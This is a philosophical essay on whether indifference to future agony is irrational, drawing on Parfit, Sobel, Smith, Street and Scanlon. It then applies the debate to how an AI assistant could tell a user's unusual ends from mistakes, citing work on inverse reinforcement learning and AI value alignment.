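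Past desires raise a related difficulty. A boy of five may want to drive a fire engine when he is fifty, but at fifty he has no reason to do it if the desire has gone. If abandoned desires don't count, perhaps desires that haven't arisen yet don't count either. Sobel replies that the principle only extends reasons a person will have later back to earlier times. It leaves open which desires give reasons, and these might only be desires about what is happening while the person has them. Shemmer finds that restriction implausible because so many desires are about the future, such as a wish to go dancing tonight.

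The principle has more trouble with future desires that a person now rejects. Sobel mentions someone who isn't vicious but knows he will become so and will then want to torture people. As stated, the principle seems to give him a reason now to help his later self do it. Sobel admits that such cases need more discussion. He could exclude future desires that conflict with the person's present values, but this would also cancel Vera's reason to take the pill if she despises the complacent woman she expects to be next month and would be glad to see her suffer. A value-based theorist can easily separate the two cases by saying that agony is worth avoiding and torture isn't worth helping along, but Sobel has to separate them without judging what the desires are for.

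Shemmer also asks how much weight future desires should have. People differ widely in how much they care about their later needs, and hardly anyone gives agony in sixty years the same weight as agony today, even allowing for uncertainty. If the principle requires equal weight, nearly everyone is irrational. Shemmer proposes that all of a person's reasons come from present desires, but that some of these desires support policies about the future with a status like that of a constitution. A passing temptation can't override such a policy, even when the person stops to reconsider it. This is a plausible account of a smoker who cares about his health and craves a cigarette. It presumably gives Vera no reason to take the pill, because she has no present concern for such a policy to protect.

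### Whether this is still a desire-based view

Parfit defines desire-based theories as those that appeal only to present desires, so Sobel's theory no longer counts as one. Sobel suspects that the definition comes from Williams, who held that a reason must be able to motivate a person after sound deliberation. Only a desire that Vera has tonight could explain her taking the pill tonight.

Sobel thinks the best desire-based theories broke with Williams some time ago by allowing reasons that move nobody. Suppose a patient has a reason to read a leaflet about his medicine. He may not feel like reading it, and his perfectly informed adviser has no motive to read it herself because she already knows what it says. He has the reason because she would want him to read it. Sobel also borrows Korsgaard's point that we can't work out what sound deliberation includes by asking what happens to motivate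 people. If it includes concern for one's future desires, Vera hasn't deliberated soundly.

Sobel says that if all this fails, desire-based theorists should give up the name but keep the view. They would still hold that nothing is worth wanting until someone wants it.

In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) answers Julia Markovits, another defender of desire-based theories, by describing a very similar view that he counts as a version of his own position. On this view, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, both now and later, and everyone has a reason to promote their own future well-being whether or not they care about it. The first claim is a desire-based theory of well-being, and the second is a value-based theory of reasons. Vera's agony will be bad for her because of the desires she will have then, and that gives her a reason tonight to avoid it. Parfit says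 that if Markovits believes this, they have resolved their main disagreements.

Sobel has therefore given up the present-desire view, and I think he has also given up part of Humean instrumentalism. On his theory, Vera's lack of concern is open to rational criticism, even though it doesn't rest on a false belief. But he hasn't accepted that some ends are better than others. If the joyless grass counter will never want anything else, the transfer principle gives no grounds for criticizing him, because his later desires agree with his present ones. A value-based theorist can still criticize him for wasting his life.

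### Smith's route from coherence to agony

In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith tries to reach the first premise of the Agony Argument without counting future desires directly. He accuses Parfit of confusing the basic claims of a desire-based theory with the claims that follow from them. A defender of the theory can't simply assert that rational people want to avoid agony, but can assert that rational people are coherent and then try to show that a coherent person would have this desire.

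Smith's argument starts from two capacities that any rational person has, to believe things for good reasons and to get what they want. These can conflict. A man who badly wants to be a great novelist may talk himself into believing that his rejected manuscript is a masterpiece. According to Smith, the capacities fit together fully only in someone who strongly desires not to interfere with their exercise, now or later, in herself or anyone else, and who also desires to help ensure that people have them. Agony makes it impossible to think straight or pursue one's aims, and Smith suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from mere pain. So a fully coherent person would want to avoid agony as a means of protecting these capacities.

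Smith is right that a desire-based theory may have implications that aren't among its basic claims, but it is doubtful that this is one of them. Vera can avoid wishful thinking about her life without wanting to protect her own capacities next month, let alone a stranger's. Smith says he can't go through all the supporting arguments in this paper, but the desires he needs are much stronger than anything a rule against conflicting attitudes seems to require.

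The argument also seems to give the wrong reason to avoid agony. Suppose without the pill Vera would spend the hour in a dreamless sleep from which nobody could wake her. She couldn't think or pursue her aims then either, so Smith's argument would give her much the same reason to take the pill. Yet an hour of agony is far worse than an hour of sleep. If she were in terrible pain but could still think clearly, his argument would give her no reason to avoid the pain.

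Parfit makes a related complaint against Markovits. A person might have a reason to want to avoid agony because in agony she would have sensations that she intensely dislikes, or because wanting to avoid it would make her set of desires more coherent. Parfit thinks that anyone who accepts the first explanation does not need the second. The same objection applies to Smith's theory.

Smith had also argued that people who ignore some of their future pain draw an arbitrary distinction, which makes their desires less unified. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Parfit answers that a preference is arbitrary only when nothing about its object gives a reason for it, and a desire-based theorist can't appeal to reasons of that kind. Sobel thinks this begs the question. If Vera has a reason to want to avoid the agony because she will hate it, then her reason comes from a fact about the agony that is also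 a fact about one of her future desires.

### A saucer of mud and a room full of radios

Vera lacks a desire that she seems to have good reason to have. Critics of Hume also describe people who have a desire that nothing seems to support. Anscombe's example is a person who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, Warren Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on radios whenever he sees that they are off, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else.

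Anscombe asks whether the first person wants the mud at all. She thinks that wanting something involves seeing it as desirable in some way, though seeing it as pleasant may be enough. If she is right, someone who sees nothing good about the mud doesn't have it as an end, so he can't be an example of someone with an irrational end. If she is wrong, he has an end that nobody else understands, but as Hubin says, that may only reflect the limits of other people's understanding.

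The man's disposition explains why he turns radios on, but Quinn thinks it gives him no reason to do so, not even a weak one. If he walked past a shop with forty silent radios in the window, it would be very hard to believe that he had forty small reasons to go in.

This is a serious problem for any theory on which desires are just dispositions to act and all of them give reasons. But Humeans don't have to hold such a theory. On Fehige's account, if the man feels nothing when he pictures a lit dial or a dark one, he doesn't want the radios on in the relevant sense. If the thought of a lit dial delights him, he seems more like any other hobbyist, and it is less obvious that he has no reason to go into the shop.

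Scanlon thinks that a richer account of desire has its own problem. He says a person usually has a desire, in the ordinary sense, when her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. If those considerations are good, they give her a reason independently of the desire, and if she judges them to be bad, the desire may persist but gives her no reason.

Sobel doubts that this works for matters of taste. He prefers Diet Coke to Diet Pepsi and can say nothing in its favour except that he likes it more. That surely gives him a reason to choose it. So being unable to say more in defence of a desire doesn't show that the desire is faulty. The important difference between him and the radio man is that he likes what he gets. This leads back to the question of whether liking is itself a kind of desire.

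These two characters are weaker counterexamples to Hume's view than Vera is. At most they show that some urges give people no reason to act on them. There is little reason not to turn on a radio, and the man would be foolish only if doing so meant giving up something, such as his supper. Vera, however, is ignoring a very strong reason if Parfit is right about agony.

### Scanlon's narrow sense of "irrational"

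Scanlon agrees with Parfit that Vera has this reason but doesn't call her irrational, because he keeps that word for people whose attitudes don't fit their own judgments. He calls attitudes such as intention, fear, admiration and desire "judgement-sensitive", meaning that an ideally rational person would form one whenever she judged that she had sufficient reason for it, and would lose it if she judged that she didn't.

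Suppose Vera thinks that future agony gives her no reason to do anything. Her attitudes match that judgment, so she isn't irrational in Scanlon's sense. But her judgment is wrong, and she fails to respond to a reason. Her brother Leo faces the same hour of agony. He judges that he ought to take the pill but doesn't intend to take it.

| View | Does Vera have a reason to take the pill? | Is Vera irrational? | Is Leo irrational? |
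| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parfit | Yes, a strong one | Yes, she isn't substantively rational | Yes |
| Scanlon | Yes, a strong one | Not in the strict sense | Yes |
| Street | No, if her values are coherent and don't support it | No | Yes, his attitudes conflict |

Parfit calls Vera irrational and Scanlon does not, but they would give her the same advice for the same reason. Street also declines to call her irrational, but disagrees with Scanlon about whether anything is wrong with her choice. That disagreement matters most here, and grouping philosophers by whether they call Vera irrational obscures it.

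Scanlon's usage usefully distinguishes two failures. Leo could find his mistake by noticing that he isn't doing what he thinks he should, whereas Vera would have to change her mind about agony. Scanlon's usage also lets a critic accept much of what Hume wanted to say about the word "reason" without accepting that nothing counts against Vera's indifference. It does sound strained, as it did when it classed Anna as irrational but not Cecile.

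The word "reason" can cause the same confusion. When some desire-based theorists say that a person has a reason to do something, they mean that she would be motivated to do it after informed and procedurally rational deliberation. Vera has no reason in that sense to take the pill, and Parfit can agree. When he says that she has a reason, he means that a fact about the agony counts in favour of taking it. He argues that theorists who use the word only in their sense aren't contradicting him, and that their theory is trivially true.

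Some philosophers suspect that this disagreement is only about words. In *Normativity*, Parfit retells Richard Hare's story about a young Swiss guest who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it. Since the young man was concerned about several things, he couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered. Hare also claimed not to understand what people could mean by asking whether values are objective. Parfit thinks Hare missed one meaning of "matters". People who say that suffering matters can mean that there is reason to care about it, and this could be true even if nobody did care.

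Parfit and Street do seem to disagree about more than words. Suppose everyone came to be like Vera, fully informed, coherent and indifferent to all agony that hadn't yet begun. Parfit would say that next month's agony would still count in favour of taking the pill tonight, and Street would deny this. Hare might agree with Parfit, as a way of expressing his own present concern about those people, so the example distinguishes his view from Parfit's less clearly.

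Parfit says that if even agony gives people no reason to avoid it, nothing else could matter either. A desire-based theorist can reply that agony matters very much to people while they are in it, and that this is the only way anything can matter.

### How anyone could know about such reasons

Parfit owes some account of how people know that agony gives them reasons regardless of what they want. They can't see or measure a reason, and he doesn't think any experiment could detect one. He compares truths about reasons to those of logic and mathematics. Arithmetic isn't false just because there are no numbers anywhere in the world, and he thinks there can likewise be truths about reasons without any strange objects that make them true.

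That may answer the worry about what exists, but it does less to explain knowledge. Mathematicians have proofs, and they usually agree about whether a proof works. Parfit can reply that proofs also start from unproved premises, and that the badness of agony is as obvious as any of them. *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) raised the difficulty about Parfit's earlier book, where he gives rational importance to pain but not to, say, the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for the difference. Parfit thinks the distinction is obviously right, which Adams says is an appeal to intuition. Parfit's later account explains part of the difference, since people dislike pain intensely and mostly don't dislike eucalyptus. But it still assumes that dislike matters, and that a dislike someone will feel next month gives them a reason tonight.

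Value-based theorists often say that reasons for desires are no more mysterious than reasons for beliefs. Smith thinks this comparison works against them. Fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that the butler did it because beliefs are correct when they are true, and the fingerprints make this one more likely to be true. To explain reasons for desires in the same way, we would have to say when a desire is correct. The obvious answer is that it is correct when its object is desirable, but then we would have to explain what makes something desirable.

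Smith considers several accounts of what makes something desirable and rejects most of them. Being good of its kind isn't enough, because lying to the guard may be a good next move for a burglar without anyone having a reason to want him to do it. If being desirable just means that there are reasons to want the thing, the explanation is circular. If desirability is an unanalysable property, as G. E. Moore believed goodness was, it is unclear why anyone should want things that have it. Smith's own answer is that something is desirable if we would want it were we fully informed and rational. On this account, desires can be correct or incorrect, but it gives Vera a reason only if Smith's argument from coherence works.

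Parfit rejects the demand for an explanation. He thinks the idea of a reason is too basic to define, and that people come to understand it by thinking thoughts that use it, such as the thought that they always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. Explanations do have to stop somewhere, but someone who doubts that Vera has a reason is doubting the example Parfit uses to teach the idea.

Evolution complicates the appeal to intuition. Animals that dreaded injury tended to leave more descendants than those that didn't. So we would expect people to be horrified by future agony, and to think that anyone who ignored it was crazy, whether or not there were any truth about reasons. Evolution also shaped people's ability to count, but that ability was useful partly because it gave them true beliefs. A man who saw two lions go into a cave and one come out was safer if he believed that one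 was still inside, because one was still there. But the dread of agony would have kept people alive just as well if agony gave them no reason to avoid it.

A value-based theorist can answer that a person in agony doesn't have to trust an inherited opinion, because she can feel how bad it is. This is the most convincing answer for someone who is in agony now, but a desire-based theorist also thinks she has a reason to want it to stop. They disagree about whether Vera has a reason tonight to avoid next month's agony, when she feels nothing and doesn't care. She can't conclude that she does just from how the agony will feel next month. She also needs either Parfit's intuition or a principle like Sobel's.

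## How an assistant could tell an unusual end from a mistake

Philosophers can stipulate that Cecile knows how much each operation will hurt. An assistant that handles her bookings sees only that she has chosen an hour of agony tomorrow over five minutes of mild pain today. If it may correct her mistakes but not her ends, it first has to work out which of the two explains the booking. At least three explanations fit:

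- She misread the leaflet and thinks that tomorrow's operation is the mild one.
- She meant to book today's operation and picked the wrong date.
- She knows what tomorrow will be like and doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

Cecile may also have ordinary ends and a reason the assistant doesn't know about. Perhaps tomorrow is the only day her sister can drive her home, and Cecile has decided that the lift is worth the pain.

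Seeing more of Cecile's bookings would help the assistant a little. If she puts every painful appointment on a Tuesday, she probably isn't picking the wrong date each time. But she might wrongly believe that the clinic's best anaesthetist works on Tuesdays.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can settle such questions by itself. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, a score for how much the person wants each outcome. Most of these programs assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Since real people also make systematic mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a program could infer if it didn't know how well the person chooses.

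They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner. The reward is what the person wants. The planner is whatever turns those wants into choices, including any biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. The program sees only the choices. Here are four pairs that would all produce Cecile's booking:

| Value to her of today's operation | Value to her of tomorrow's operation | How she chooses | What she books |
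| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Always takes the option she wants more | Tomorrow |
| 1 | 0 | Always takes the option she wants less | Tomorrow |
| 0 | 0 | Books tomorrow whatever she wants | Tomorrow |
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option she wants more, but has mixed up the two operations | Tomorrow |

The top row pairs a perfect planner with a strange reward, and the next row pairs a perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward. Most people would guess that the bottom row is correct.

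The table covers a single choice, but for their proof Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program is told what the person would do in every possible situation. For any reward, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward. And if a reward and a planner together fit the behaviour, they still fit when we reverse both, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way.

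Suppose the assistant reads the leaflet aloud and Cecile switches from tomorrow's operation to today's. Two explanations fit both her original choice and the switch. The more natural one is that she wanted to avoid pain all along and had the facts wrong. The other is that she wants agony and always does the reverse of what her beliefs recommend. In that case, she booked tomorrow's operation because she thought today's was the agonising one, and switched when she learned that tomorrow's was.

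### Why simplicity doesn't pick the sensible story

Armstrong and Mindermann give two arguments that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help us reject the second story, even if it seems silly. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Reversing an explanation of Cecile's behavior takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The explanation and its reverse are therefore almost equally complex, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to avoid pain or to suffer it.

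The other argument compares the lengths of sensible and empty explanations. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. An empty explanation, such as "she wants to do whatever she does", is hardly longer than this minimum. A sensible one probably has to be longer, because it also has to include which of her choices were mistakes and how bad each one was. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. For example, they note that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include details like that.

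Both arguments assume a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. Someone could rig a language so that the sensible explanation was the shortest, but they would first need to know which explanation was sensible.

A tie like this wouldn't matter much in physics. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, observes that when two theories make exactly the same predictions, people can use either one. But an assistant acts on the wants it attributes to Cecile, so it would try to arrange agony for her under one explanation and prevent it under the other.

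A philosopher might reply that someone who always does the opposite of what would satisfy a desire doesn't really have that desire, since wanting something partly means tending to pursue it. This is a good reason to dismiss the perfectly bad planner. It doesn't help an assistant decide whether Cecile has misread the leaflet or is indifferent to Tuesdays, because in both cases she is doing what she thinks will get her what she wants.

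Armstrong and Mindermann give an example with the same structure. A poker player with a very strong hand calls an opponent who has been playing confidently. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and judges from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If she were a computer program, we could read her code to see which estimate she had used, but we would have to be sure that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that chance.

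People nevertheless judge all the time what others want and when they have made a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as choosing reasonably, which they didn't learn from observation alone. An assistant also needs some assumptions like these.

Two natural assumptions conflict in Cecile's case, because she wants tomorrow's operation if she chooses well but has made a mistake if she wants what most people want. Liu et al. (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that models including GPT-4o expected people to choose more rationally than they do. The models' inferences from other people's decisions closely matched those humans drew. An assistant that expects people to be more rational than they are would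 sometimes take a person's mistake as evidence of an unusual end.

### How accurately current systems infer motives

Inferring preferences from behaviour can work very well under suitable assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved route recommendations by 16–24%. But the inference is easier here because nearly all travellers want to reach a destination and take a fairly sensible route.

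Another approach is to train a system on people whose goals the researchers already know. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated robot tasks. Their system inferred goals about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. This approach doesn't need a theory of how people choose, but it does need new people to behave like those in the training data. If the data included thousands of patients who had misread a leaflet and nobody like Cecile, the system would presumably infer that she had misread hers.

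Inferring motives from ordinary conversation is harder. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with AI models about tasks of their own choosing and privately noted why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. Three leading models of early 2026 then tried to guess these thoughts from the conversations. Another model scored the guesses from 1 to 5 for similarity to what the person had written, with 3 meaning partial overlap. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. Jin and colleagues explain that several reasons often fit the same words, and that the right one may depend on constraints the person never mentions. Newer models may guess better, but they too will have to guess if Cecile hasn't mentioned her sister's car.

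A system that observes people for longer has more evidence about their motives. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, recorded people's screens for at least four days and used language models to infer their motives. Nine participants rated the accuracy of statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. The inferred motives averaged 1.30, while statements from an earlier system that mostly stuck to observable facts averaged 1.72, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. That is impressive, but the participants were rating statements they had been shown, and people easily accept a plausible account of their own motives. In Jin and colleagues' study, by contrast, people wrote down their reasons without seeing any guesses.

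In one error from Zhao and colleagues' study, the system mistook one of a participant's ends for a fault. It correctly identified that his cooking with friends competed with his research, but it treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two were in tension but not that this was bad for him.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether models could work out the goals of a simulated person with false beliefs. The models saw the true situation, the plan the person expected and only some of the person's goals. On one kind of planning puzzle, the strongest model identified 55% of the hidden goals but found the complete set in only 15% of the puzzles. On another, the figures were 75% and 56%. The models were fairly small, and more capable ones might do much better. None asked a question unless told to, although the prompts did call for an answer. When the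 researchers told them to ask, their results improved greatly on some kinds of puzzle.

### Asking and informing

The assistant can ask Cecile which day she meant to book and which operation she expects to hurt more. It can then read her the leaflet and see whether she changes the booking. Hume applied this last test to his longing for a fruit.

| Explanation | Day she meant to book | Operation she expects to hurt more | What she does after hearing the leaflet |
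| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She misread the leaflet | Tomorrow | Today's | Switches to today |
| She picked the wrong date | Today | Tomorrow's | Switches to today |
| She is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays | Tomorrow | Tomorrow's | Keeps tomorrow |

If Cecile knew the facts but could only get a lift tomorrow, she would give the same answers as someone who was indifferent. So the assistant should also ask her why she wants tomorrow.

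Her answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them. The assistant has to assume that she understands the questions and answers sincerely. This assumption is modest and doesn't rely on anyone else's view of what she should want.

Economists have run experiments that resemble this test. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many people revised their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that their original choices were mistakes by their own standards.

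Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, repeated the exercise with lotteries that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly". In this example, a single random draw determines what both lotteries would pay:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

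Lotteries A and B each give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only a 38% chance, so A looks plainly better. Still, someone who picks A may win nothing and see that B would have paid €30, and a person who hates that kind of regret might choose B on purpose. In an earlier study with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose B. We can't tell from their choices alone whether they misjudged the odds or wanted to avoid regret.

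Herweg and colleagues let people reconsider all the choices that bore on each of four rules. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it. The rest were mistakes. For three of the rules, significantly more people broke them intentionally than by mistake. The exception was the rule that favours lottery A.

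The two experiments' results may differ partly because they presented the rules differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck listed the sensible rules alongside absurd ones, and critics think this made the sensible ones look more attractive. An assistant's wording could similarly affect whether Cecile changes her mind.

People may also stick to a choice because they haven't understood the objection. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine re-examined the original experiment in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) and found that people regarded violations as mistakes for only two of the rules. The paper suggests that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when prompted. The same test would be much less reliable for pension charges than for a leaflet about pain, which is easy to follow.

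If Cecile does change her booking, that isn't conclusive either, because she might give in just to end an awkward conversation. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they like the products. An assistant that nagged Cecile into switching and then recorded that she had wanted today's operation all along would make the same error.

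### Assuming that people want normal things

Hardly anyone is indifferent to agony, so it is sensible to suspect that Cecile has made a mistake. Suppose that one patient in 100 misreads the leaflet, one in a million doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and everybody in both groups books for tomorrow. Then her booking is 10,000 times more likely to come from misreading than from indifference, which is an excellent reason to ask her about it.

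But the same assumption can outweigh her answer. Suppose she hears what the leaflet says and keeps her booking. Every indifferent patient would do this, and perhaps one in 100 of those who had misread the leaflet would too, because they weren't listening properly. She is still 100 times more likely to be confused than indifferent. A second check of the same quality would make the odds even, and a third would make indifference 100 times more likely. But someone who has misunderstood twice will probably misunderstand again, so repeated checks would shift the odds by less than this, and an assistant with strong enough expectations about what people want might never believe her.

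An estimate of how many patients share an end isn't a claim about what anyone should want, but whoever made it had to decide which past patients had misread the leaflet and which had unusual ends. Nobody could have settled that from records of their behaviour without further assumptions. If Cecile has shown that she understands, an assistant that still calls her confused because other people hate agony is judging her by their ends rather than her own.

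### What each theory requires the assistant to know

On a desire-based theory, the assistant needs only facts about Cecile, such as what she believes and what she would want if she pictured tomorrow accurately. If Sobel is right that future desires count, it also needs to know whether she will be desperate for the pain to stop. Some of these facts are very hard to discover, but none is about what is worth wanting. If only her present informed desires count, and she has understood the leaflet and imagined the hour properly, then on this theory she is not making a mistake.

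Cecile's choices aren't the only evidence of what she wants. If Fehige is right about what wanting involves, the assistant could also ask her how she feels when she imagines tomorrow's operation, though it would still have to trust her answer.

On a value-based theory, the assistant needs the same facts, because it has to know whether to explain the leaflet or change the date. It also has to know what is worth wanting. If agony gives everyone a strong reason to avoid it, and nothing else favours tomorrow, Cecile is making a mistake whether she has misread the leaflet or is indifferent. The assistant can therefore know that she is making a mistake before it finds out which one.

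The man who cooks with his friends is a harder case than agony, because to judge him an assistant would need to know how much friendship is worth compared with research. On a desire-based theory, his considered disagreement is very strong evidence that Zhao and colleagues' system was wrong about him. He might be wrong himself on a value-based theory, and more recordings of his screen wouldn't show whether he was. Records of what most people want would give the assistant some evidence if people tend to want what is worth wanting, but an assistant that relied on them entirely would count every rare end as a mistake.

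Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. Parfit's Tuesday man could be very good at all three and still ignore a reason to avoid agony, if there is one. Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A highly intelligent system might never form the beliefs that motivate by themselves, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might even be so unlike a human mind that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. But if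 Bostrom is right, an assistant could infer Cecile's ends perfectly and still neither care about them nor recognise any reason to spare her the agony.

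## What each view lets an AI assistant correct

Suppose Cecile's assistant has read her the leaflet, asked about lifts home and become sure that she simply doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. It still has to do something about her booking, and the right action depends on what its developers want it to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possibilities.

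| What the assistant follows | What that means | What it does for Cecile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Books tomorrow |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by what she says | Books tomorrow |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Books tomorrow, and may move other painful appointments to Tuesdays unasked |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were informed and rational | Books tomorrow, if "rational" only means good at choosing means |
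| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Steers her towards today |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Depends on how those values weigh her choice against her pain |

Gabriel finds problems with each of the simpler targets. Following instructions literally can ruin the person who gives them, as happened to King Midas when he got exactly what he asked for. People's intentions may rest on mistakes. Their behaviour is a poor guide because they sometimes choose things that harm them, whether from ignorance, addiction or a wish to hurt themselves. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want very little.

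Serving informed preferences avoids many of these errors. But Gabriel points out, citing Hume, that a fully informed person who reasons well about means could still have any end, including harming themselves or others. An assistant that served informed preferences would therefore need limits from another source.

Those limits could come from a stronger idea of rationality, on which reason also requires people to choose worthwhile ends. Gabriel's example is a version of the grass counter who neglects his health and relationships to count grass. But he calls this idea of rationality "contested and indeterminate". Some philosophers deny that reason applies to ends, and those who think it does disagree about which ends it favours. Joseph Raz allows a wide variety, while Kant thought reason led everyone to the moral law. Gabriel suggests that developers choose less disputed goals.

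He thinks well-being is one of these, since most people accept that health, security, education and close relationships are good for a person. That's true, but it doesn't avoid the dispute about Cecile. An assistant that served people's interests would steer her away from what she wants, whether or not it called her irrational. It would also get in the way of Parfit's rescuer, who knowingly chooses a painful death to save several others.

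Gabriel treats people's interests as a limit on what an AI may do rather than as the AI's whole purpose. He prefers principles that combine a person's own direction with constraints, such as Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. He thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, not to discover the true ones. If so, developers can decide what an assistant may do about Cecile's booking without first deciding whether she is irrational.

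### What counts as the principal's own standards

People with different beliefs might accept that an assistant may correct only what is wrong by its principal's own standards, but this principle is ambiguous. Suppose Tom asks his assistant to book the 6 a.m. flight on Saturday because it is the cheapest.

- If Tom's standards are his present desires, and what he wants most right now is to save money, there is nothing to correct.
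- If they include coherence, the assistant may find a fault. Perhaps Tom also intends to have breakfast with his sister that morning, and knows he can't do both. The assistant can point out the conflict without having a view on whether breakfast matters more than money.
- If they are his informed desires, the request may be a mistake even without a conflict. Perhaps Tom would happily pay $40 more for a later flight if he pictured getting up at three in the morning.

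Even if only a person's present desires count, an assistant can correct some of their requests. The man wants gin and is about to drink petrol by mistake, so his own desire is enough to justify telling him what is in the bottle.

On the informed-desire view, an assistant can correct much more, but it is less clear whose standards it is applying. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) discuss proposals to "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias or addiction. They object that somebody has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and that the preferences themselves don't settle this. Sobel's partial answer is that information should show people what they are choosing. This explains why Tom should picture the early start, but it doesn't settle whether a smoker's craving distorts his wish to quit or that wish distorts his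 enjoyment of smoking.

Another difficulty is that learning facts isn't the only way people change their minds. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that someone may practise an art to come to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. Her later preferences needn't be better informed or more rational than her earlier ones. If they conflict, an assistant can't choose between them just by asking which are better informed.

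Cecile has a small version of this problem, because she knows that tomorrow she will wish she had gone in today. The booking is a mistake by her own standards only if those include the standards she will have tomorrow.

### Six cases and five views

The table below shows whether each of six cases counts as a mistake under each view. Each column covers one view alone, so the coherence column ignores false beliefs, although most modern Humeans care about both coherence and true belief. "Street" stands for the view that a person's reasons follow from the values they already hold.

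| Case | Strict Hume | Means-end coherence | Informed desires | Street | Parfit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man drinks petrol, taking it for gin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man who intends to live sits singing in a burning hotel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cecile books agony because it falls on a Tuesday | No | No | Only if future desires count | No | Yes |
| A man counts blades of grass, his only pleasure | No | No | No | No | No, as long as he enjoys it |
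| Vera won't take a pill to prevent agony next month | No | No | Only if future desires count | No | Yes |
| Caligula tortures people for fun | No | No | No | No | Yes, he has reason to stop |

An assistant that checked only for coherence would let the man drink the petrol. On Parfit's view he has no reason to drink it, though he isn't irrational. Parfit (2001) also describes the reverse case, in which a dangerous treatment would save someone's life but she doesn't know this. It would be irrational for her to take the treatment, although it is what she has most reason to do. If her assistant has this information, it should tell her, even though her refusal is rational. So an assistant that looked only for irrationality would miss some of the most useful corrections it could make.

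On the strict Humean view, the assistant has nothing to correct in the burning hotel case, because the man already knows about the fire. On all the other views, the assistant can tell him that he intends to live and therefore needs to leave.

Each column gives the same answer for Cecile and Vera. Parfit can add that Cecile draws an arbitrary line, but her mistake is worth correcting because of the agony. On informed-desire theories, the answer for both women depends on whether future desires count, as Sobel thinks they do. If they do, the assistant would give both women the same advice as on Parfit's view, though for a different reason. If they don't, it has nothing to say once the women have understood and imagined the pain. For these two patients, then, a developer's choice of a desire-based theory matters less than whether that theory counts future desires.

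Street's column looks much like the one for informed desires, but the two views can differ. For example, if enough vivid reminders would cure Nora's aversion to dancing, Brandt would call the aversion irrational. On Street's view, it is one of Nora's starting points, and an assistant could question it only if it conflicted with other things she values.

Even on Parfit's view, the original grass counter makes no mistake. The answer is less clear for Gabriel's version, in which the man neglects his health and friendships. An assistant that followed Parfit would have to weigh the pleasure of counting against those losses, while a Humean assistant would ask whether the man minds them.

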